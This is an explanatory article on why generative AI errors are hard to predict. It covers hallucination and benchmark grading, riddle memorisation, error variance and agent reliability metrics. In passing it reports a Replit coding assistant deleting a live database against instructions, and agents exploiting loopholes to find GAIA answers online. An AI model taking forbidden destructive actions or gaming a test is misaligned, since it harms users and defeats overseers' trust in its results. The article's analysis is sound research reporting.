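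Kalai and colleagues therefore look at errors more generally by comparing writing statements with judging them. They consider using a pretrained model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a set threshold, and testing it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false statements when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging. Misspellings are easy to recognise, so this minimum is close to zero for them. For unknown birthdays, the judge is wrong about half the time, so almost every answer the model writes will be false.

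When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters are not directly available to it. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek-V3's error came from a poor method, which developers can improve, rather than from a missing fact.

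### Guessing and declining to answer

These limits apply to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to decline questions, which breaks its calibration to the training text but also makes it invent less. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never invents anything is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and respond "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI, which employs most of the paper's authors, concludes in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can decline to answer. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the models on sale still guess.

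Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test language models. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. Suppose that two models can both answer 60 of 100 questions reliably. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and happens to get 10 of the 40 right, so it scores 70, although it has made 30 false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

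The alternative is to state a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. In the example with two models, the cautious one still scores 60, and the guesser scores 70 − 30 × 9 = −200.

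The usual grading provably rewards guessing, but the best evidence that this is why models guess is indirect. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simple safeguard. Each model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. This works to the extent that invented answers vary between attempts. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

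| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % | Right with safeguard, % | Wrong with safeguard, % | No answer with safeguard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would accept that trade, but a developer who judged by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard for all four models.

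The same experiment suggests that changing the instructions will not be enough. When the researchers told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, the models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

A system that often declines to answer is less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that do not exist, and the models that declined most of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. The wording of a question also affected how often models invented an answer. Six models did so in 33.4% of cases when asked what a made-up concept meant, but in only 16.2%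 when asked whether it existed.

### Improbable answers and familiar questions

Language models also make mistakes on tasks where no fact is missing and the answer follows from a rule. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training on next-token prediction should make models favor probable text even in such tasks. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leading models at the time. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears far more often in text.

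GPT-4 also made errors on rare versions of a task. Ciphers on the internet often shift letters by 13 places but rarely by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The second answer is as fluent as the first, and a reader without the encoded text could not tell which was wrong.

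Models that write out intermediate steps do better but show the same tendency. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the cipher test with OpenAI's o1, whose accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

Tests on 2026 models suggest the same thing, although they use different tasks. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested a range of models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on Dutch word puzzles. The models found puzzles with familiar answers easier, but so did people.

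People and models differ more when a question resembles a well-known one. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if the trick were still there.

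To see whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models often retrieved an answer instead of working one out. But the researchers tested all nine models without the extended reasoning that many users now switch on, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), an earlier test with altered logic puzzles, found that asking models to reason step by step reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

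### How often current models give false answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broadest current tests, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer difficult factual questions in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software from memory, without a search tool. The instructions, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, include the advice that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One sample question is about the year in which a philosopher introduced a particular phrase.

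Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate is not the share of all answers that are false. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version with harder questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

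The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures allow a rough comparison per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 gave 68 right answers and had a net score of 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers and left about 10 questions without a full answer. Its hallucination rate was therefore close to 70%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 37 questions without a full answer. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130, though either might answer differently if told of the penalty.

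A model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to say when it does not know an answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a news report from the spring of 2026, describes the same combination of wide knowledge and frequent wrong answers in GPT-5.5. A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

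*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, finds a similar pattern on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the short factual questions. Two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais models mostly declined to answer. The developers of Jais ran the comparison themselves, so it is weaker evidence about their own models than about the general tendency to guess.

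These percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Artificial Analysis chose questions that are hard for leading models, and many commercial systems can search the web, which reduces false answers. But Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that the usual grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing, and that searching does not help a model count the letters in a word.

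## Why is it hard to say in advance which output will be wrong?

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong across many outputs, but does not identify which ones are wrong. If a language model answers 95 of every 100 test questions correctly, a user can infer that a given answer is probably right, but only if the question resembles those in the test. The user still does not know which questions the model gets wrong or how much harm an error could do.

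AI agents are language models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents can succeed equally often but fail in different ways. Two agents that manage files might both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks might always fail on the same 40%, so its owner could give those to a person. Another might have a 60% chance of completing any given task, so no group of tasks would be safe to leave to it. A single failure can also matter far more than the average success rate. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

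### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Statisticians split error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the truth, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose someone weighs 70 kilograms. A bathroom scale that always shows 72 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A scale that shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. In both cases

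average squared error = bias² + variance = 4,

but the owner can correct the scale with the constant error by subtracting two kilograms. No such correction helps with the other scale, because the owner can't tell whether today's reading is too high or too low.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this split to language models by asking one model the same question many times. They define

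error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with the variances and the total errors each added up over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time. A value of 1 means that its average answer is right and every error is a departure from it.

One version of the calculation represents an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If there are two options and the model picks the right one with probability q, bias² is 2(1 − q)² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). They add up to 2(1 − q), so the error-incoherence for that question is q.

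Two models could each get 90% of their answers right on ten such questions. Model A always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B gets each question right in nine attempts out of ten, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A tester can find the question model A gets wrong by asking it all ten once, but even after testing model B all day, they won't know which question it will get wrong next.

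Error-incoherence does not measure how often a model errs. If model B improved to 99% accuracy on every question, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.99, even though it would make only a tenth as many mistakes.

### What happens when a model answers thirty times

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of Chinese models in several sizes. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and bugs in real software for the models to fix. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers preceded each question with ten different sets of worked examples in turn and drew three answers for each set. The variance measured on those tests therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and sampling.

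All of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers sorted the questions by the average length of that reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and on every kind of test. In the software test, they counted actions instead of measuring length, and errors varied more on tasks that needed more actions.

Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the length of the reasoning could just reflect how hard the question is. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy. A user with a single answer can therefore take unusually long reasoning as a sign that another attempt might end differently, but it hardly changes the chance that this answer is wrong.

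*Another short critique of the Anthropic "hot mess" paper* accepts the correlation but argues that it may come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the options plausible, whereas a long argument can arrive at any of them. If so, the pattern would appear with any model. The experiment can't settle whether this explanation is right. Another result suggests that long reasoning need not cause inconsistency. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

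The effect of model size on how consistent errors were depended on the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, using the amount of reasoning the largest model wrote to group the questions by difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more often the same each time. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Something like this is expected when a model goes from always failing a question to sometimes answering it correctly. A single test is then less likely to reveal the larger model's weak points.

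Averaging answers removes part of the error. The researchers drew 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias did not change. Suppose, for example, that bias² is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03, so the total error falls from 0.4 to 0.13 and error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. Most of what remains is the mistake that the model makes every time, which further averaging will not remove. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested can also miss such mistakes, because the repeated wrong answers agree with one another. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions have consequences, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again.

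Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used instead of "error-incoherence". In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues that the researchers slide between their technical definition and the everyday meaning. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent. In a reply to the post, the research team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for future AI. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended the findings. He calls the relation between model size and error-incoherence complex, and the relation between task length and error-incoherence extremely robust.

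Much of that dispute is about whether a very advanced AI would pursue goals of its own, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether today's answer is right. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a more relevant complaint, that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies. If so, an engineer can learn from a high value that errors vary, but not what to do about them.

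The models Hägele and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025 are also old by now. All three companies that make them have since released more capable ones, so the size of the effects may have changed. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, which includes models released up to May 2026, still finds variation between runs.

### Identical requests

The same request can produce different answers even at temperature zero, a setting where the program always takes the most probable token and so should give the same answer each time.

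Rounding can make a language model answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and after the next addition it has 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and a server divides this work differently depending on how many other users' requests it is handling, so the results can differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice.

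*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes this problem, and Rabanser and colleagues cite it to explain why agents vary at temperature zero. An engineer who controls the server can fix the order of the additions, usually with some loss of speed, but a customer of a commercial service normally can't. Even with a fixed order, the model can still give wrong answers.

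Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. They also used 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and paying refunds, and included only tasks that another team had confirmed to be free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

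They score consistency as follows. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

For a task that the agent completes 90% of the time, this is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64. The table gives the score for several success rates, along with the calculated chance that five independent attempts all succeed.

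| Success rate on a task, % | Consistency | Chance of five successes in a row, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 90 | 0.64 | 59 |
| 80 | 0.36 | 33 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 3 |

An agent that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer who shows only the best attempt can therefore make the agent look dependable.

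The score treats success and failure alike, so a task that always fails also gets a 1. The least accurate agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency. Across all 15 agents, the scores ran from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores are slightly too high because they are based on only five attempts. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 over five attempts, not zero.

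The agents also varied in how they worked, tending to choose the same kinds of action on each run, such as a search or a database query, but in a different order. Similarity between runs was 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Not all of this variation comes from the models, since web pages can change or fail to load between runs.

### Reworded requests

Real users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. To imitate this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, adding typing errors, abbreviations and half-finished sentences but keeping all the information. In one example, a formal question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a message ending in "latest census pls".

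The researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. The scores on the tracker run from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.76 means that for every 100 tasks an agent completed before, it completed 76 after the rewording. In a separate test, the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail, for example by simulating an unresponsive server. Eight of the 15 agents lost no measurable accuracy. Agents coped better with a dead server than with a casual tone. An agent that receives an error message can tell that something has gone wrong, but one that misreads a request gets no such sign.

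Rewording the task instructions hurt agents' performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading rarely matters. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent off on a different web search, and later steps compound the error.

The score probably understates how hard it is to predict individual errors. It compares two averages, so an agent that fails ten tasks it used to complete and completes ten it used to fail gets a perfect score. The car-wash question is an extreme example of how wording affects results, with answers ranging from always wrong to always right depending on the instructions that came before it.

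### Difficulty and what people expect

When people judge whether someone else can do a task, they usually start from how hard it is. Language models also do worse on harder tasks, on average. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, every model did worse on the harder levels. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that questions people found difficult were also difficult for the models they tested, which are now several generations old. But those models made errors even on the easiest questions, and there was no level of difficulty at which people checking the answers could be relied on to notice the errors. The later models in the study were also more likely than the earlier ones to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question.

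Newer models still have no set of easy questions that they reliably answer correctly. The models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 failed questions with flaws that a child could spot.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency typically rose steadily or fell steadily from the easy to the hard level of the GAIA benchmark, depending on the model. It probably rose for models that had begun to fail every time. They did not find that answers varied most on tasks of middling difficulty, which one might expect because a model should nearly always complete easy tasks and nearly always fail hard ones. A user who knows only that a task is hard therefore can't say whether the agent will fail every time or only sometimes.

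People also use the answers they have seen to judge how a model will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) told people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked how this changed their expectations about another. A program could learn to predict these changes, but people's expectations did not match the models' actual performance well. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it in areas where it was unreliable.

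When a person succeeds at a hard task, that is good evidence that they can do easier, related ones. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first and differential equations depend on them. A language model learns both from the same text at the same time, so its success at the harder task is weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

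The models in that study are also out of date, but the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues suggests that the mismatch persists. Removing the trick from the riddles helped people and hurt the models, so anyone who used their own sense of difficulty to decide which riddles to give a model would have chosen the wrong ones. This is indirect evidence about expectations, because Fascendini and colleagues did not ask people to predict the models' answers.

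Generative AI makes more errors when a fact is rare in the training text, when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, and when a question looks like a famous one but isn't. A user can seldom tell whether a question meets any of these conditions. Nobody outside the company knows how often a particular fact occurred in the training text, and a question that resembles a famous riddle looks harmless to someone who has never heard the riddle. Even a researcher who knew all of this could only estimate the probability of an error for each question, and repeated attempts at the same question might still produce different answers.

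### Whether a system can flag its own errors

Unpredictable errors would matter much less if the system gave a warning when it was about to make one. A system is calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Good calibration is not enough to find the errors. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are no help in deciding which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the agent was more confident about every success than about any failure.

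The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task. Other methods use the model's internal probabilities, but companies often do not give customers access to these. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was somewhat underconfident, the only model in the study that consistently was. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident, though the newer Claude models were less so.

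Discrimination was weaker. Scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, so when a success was paired with a failure, even the best agent was at least as confident about the failure in roughly a quarter of the pairs. The most accurate agent, which got 80.0% of tasks right, scored only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the tasks it had failed. On GAIA, discrimination had not noticeably improved over two years and was worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it had generally improved, but setting aside the least confident results still gave most models no clear benefit, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained modestly.

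A company could still use such scores to choose which results people check, since a score of 0.75 is better than picking results at random. But a reviewer who checked only low-confidence results would miss many failures.

### Whether reliability is improving

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their twelve metrics into one reliability score, the average of consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and predictability, which covers the agent's stated confidence. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly.

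Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable. Larger models tended to be better calibrated, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can tackle a task in more ways.

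The table compares the least and the most accurate agents on the tracker.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 16.7 | 80.0 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency, all measures | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in reliability, and some of that follows from accuracy alone. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reported 95% confidence on every task would score about 0.25 if it completed 16.7% of them and 0.82 if it completed 80%. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, so it could have reached that score without being able to recognise its own failures. This is consistent with how poorly its confidence separates its successes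 from its failures.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that reliability is improving. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also had the highest scores for getting the same outcome consistently, between 0.81 and 0.87. Most of the others scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Higher accuracy itself raises this score, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary, but customers still benefit. Robustness was already close to its maximum for most agents, so an average that includes it can't rise much. The most recent models also broke the rules of their task less often. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. However, GPT-4o judged whether rules had been broken, and its judgements contain errors.

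Part of the earlier pessimism came from a mistake in the consistency formula. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The formula in that first version gave a task zero unless all five attempts had the same outcome, so four successes and one failure scored the same as an even split. Readers spotted the problem, and under the corrected formula, four successes in five attempts score 0.36. The final version of the study also closed several loopholes that had let agents find the GAIA answers, for instance on websites that host copies of the test.

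The study has other limits. It covers two sets of tasks, and the agents used only one kind of supporting software for each, so better software might make the same models more consistent. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, where developers often allow some randomness to get better answers.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they could be wrong because their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving fast enough in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it kept improving at the same rate, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The researchers doubt it will, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

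They also consider whether accuracy could become so high that nobody would need to predict the remaining errors. They think agents that act alone where the stakes are high would need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. The most accurate agent on the tracker fails on 20% of its tasks, so it would have to fail 200 times less often to reach even 99.9%.

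## When can a mistake be tolerated?

A success rate of 99.9% is more than most illustrators need and far too low for aircraft flight controls. The difference lies in what happens after an error. For example, suppose the same picture of a six-fingered hand appears in five places.

| Use | Likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private joke | None | Yes, by deleting the picture | The sender, if anyone |
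| Video game | Complaints from players | Yes, with an update | The studio |
| Advertisement | Mockery and wasted spending | Partly, since copies keep circulating | The advertiser |
| Anatomy textbook | Students learn something false | Only in the next edition | Students, and perhaps their patients |
| Surgical guide | A wrong cut | Often not | The patient |

The uses also differ in how likely someone is to notice the mistake before it does harm. Editors check a textbook, but its readers are still learning the subject, so they will struggle to notice what the editors missed.

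An extra finger would probably do little harm even in a surgical guide, since any surgeon would notice it. The danger comes from less obvious errors by the same generator, such as a nerve drawn a few millimetres from its true course.

Whether an error rate is tolerable also depends on how many of the outputs are used. An illustrator who generates twenty pictures of a hand and publishes one needs only one good picture. If a company sends a different picture to each of 10,000 customers and the error rate is one in 1,000, it should expect about ten bad ones.

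### Weighing benefit against error

A simple rule combines most of these factors. Using a generated output is worthwhile if

B > p(1 − d)C + r,

where B is the benefit of using the output, p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that checking catches, C is the cost of an uncaught error, and r is the cost of checking. The term p(1 − d)C is the average loss per output from errors that get past the check.

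Without any checking, d and r are zero, and the rule becomes p < B/C. If the benefit is $10, an error that costs $20 can be tolerated if the error rate is below 50%, and one that costs $100 million only if the rate is below one in ten million.

Checking can make a poor generator usable. Suppose 13% of a generator's pictures of hands show the wrong number of fingers, each usable picture is worth $10, and publishing a bad one costs $200. Without a check, the average loss is 0.13 × $200 = $26 per picture, so the generator isn't worth using. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and costs $2 per picture cuts the loss to $2.60, which brings the total cost to $4.60, well below the benefit.

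The same approach fails when an error costs $100 million. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the average loss is $100,000 per output. A reviewer who caught 99% of the errors would reduce that loss to $1,000, which is still a hundred times the benefit. Even a free check would have to miss fewer than one error in 10,000 for the benefit to exceed the loss. In the test by Burgess and colleagues, people missed more than a third of the labelled hand errors.

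### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats C as a single number, although errors by the same system can differ enormously in cost. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $20 and the remaining one costs $100 million. The average cost is then about $100,000, so the highest tolerable error rate for a $10 benefit is one in 10,000. A tester who examined 300 errors would have a 74% chance of seeing only $20 errors, and would in that case set the limit at 50%.

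*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. It argues that average performance is a weak guide where rare failures cause most of the harm to society. It also argues that the usual training of generative models makes the problem worse, because it rewards accuracy in typical cases and smooths away the rare ones that planners most need to consider.

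The rule also needs a value for p that applies to the actual use. As the tests of reworded requests showed, an error rate measured on carefully worded questions may not hold for hastily written ones. The rule has smaller omissions too, such as the cost of replacing a rejected output and of rejecting good ones by mistake.

A more serious gap is that the rule adds up costs and benefits without considering who bears or receives them. A $100 million loss to one family counts the same as a $10 loss to each of ten million shareholders. Someone who posts a silly picture accepts the risk of looking foolish, but a patient may not know that a generative model helped write the surgeon's guide. The hospital saves money, while the patient suffers an injury they never agreed to risk. Compensation can make up for lost money but not for a death, and putting a price on a death does not make it acceptable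 to the person at risk. Aviation authorities avoid this calculation for individual failures by setting stricter probability limits for more severe effects.

### Games and advertisements

In entertainment, a wrong finger count endangers nobody, so one might expect C to be close to zero. In December 2024, players of the shooting game Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 complained about a picture of a six-fingered zombie Father Christmas. Push Square (2024) reported that many took it as a sign of careless AI use, while others insisted that the extra finger referred to the sixth game in the series. Early in 2025, a notice on the game's page in the online shop Steam disclosed that its developers used generative AI for some of the game's contents. Kotaku's *Call Of Duty Discloses AI Slop After Months Of Players Complaining* points out that the notice does not specify which contents, so it does not confirm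 that the zombie was AI-generated.

The complaints came after what PC Gamer calls a historically successful launch, so they can hardly have ruined the game. But the magazine also mentions that an earlier suspect picture was part of a $15 bundle. Players tend to be less forgiving of a flaw in something they paid for separately.

A clearer case is Crimson Desert, a game released in March 2026, which contained a painting of a battle in which the soldiers' bodies merged with those of their horses. The game sold two million copies on its first day, according to TweakTown's *Pearl Abyss apologizes for AI-Generated artwork in Crimson Desert*. The developer, Pearl Abyss, confirmed that the game contained AI-made art. It said staff had made the pictures as early drafts and had meant to replace them, according to VGC's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art* (2026).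 The company apologised, began an audit of everything in the game and promised to replace the pictures in updates.

PC Gamer's *Crimson Desert team apologizes after players find AI art in the game* reports that two other studios, Ubisoft and Sandfall, had given much the same explanation for AI art in their own games. If the explanations are true, all three studios had planned to remove the pictures but failed to do so. GamesRadar+'s *Despite Crimson Desert's AI backlash, Pearl Abyss is now implementing the tech* reports that Pearl Abyss has since extended its use of AI to its whole development process.

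Advertisers have less room for error than game studios, because an advertisement is meant to make people think well of a product. In Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement of 2024, trucks slid along the road without turning their wheels, and Santa's hand was too large for his body, according to a commentary from West Virginia University (2024). The 2025 version mostly replaced people with animals. The wheels now turned, but some trucks had too many wheels or misplaced axles, according to eWeek's *Coca-Cola Gets Into AI-Generated Spirit With Holiday Ads*. In a report carried by Mediastreet (2025), the studio behind the 2025 version praised Coca-Cola for using AI "rather than waiting for it to be 100% ready".

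In LeMagIT's *Coca-Cola persiste et signe dans la publicité générée par IA* (2025), Coca-Cola executive Islam ElDessouky defends the advertisement as one of the best-rated in the company's history and argues that viewers care more about the story than the technology. A company's account of its own success is weak evidence, but so are angry comments online, since people who didn't notice the wheels had no reason to complain.

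For Christmas 2026, Coca-Cola released advertisements showing family and friends celebrating together. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, describes this as a turn away from AI-generated advertising after the backlash. The timing suggests that the company cared about damage to its reputation, but it does not prove that the criticism caused the change.

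### Who pays for the error

In June 2026, the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a racing bicycle with handlebars at both ends. REI said that Meta, which owns Instagram, had automatically enrolled it in an AI tool that altered the manufacturer's photograph. Thubron reports in *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* that the advertisement ran for a week before REI removed it, apologised and left the programme. The tool had also altered the face of the model Amity Rockwell, who had agreed to a photo shoot and was bewildered by the result.

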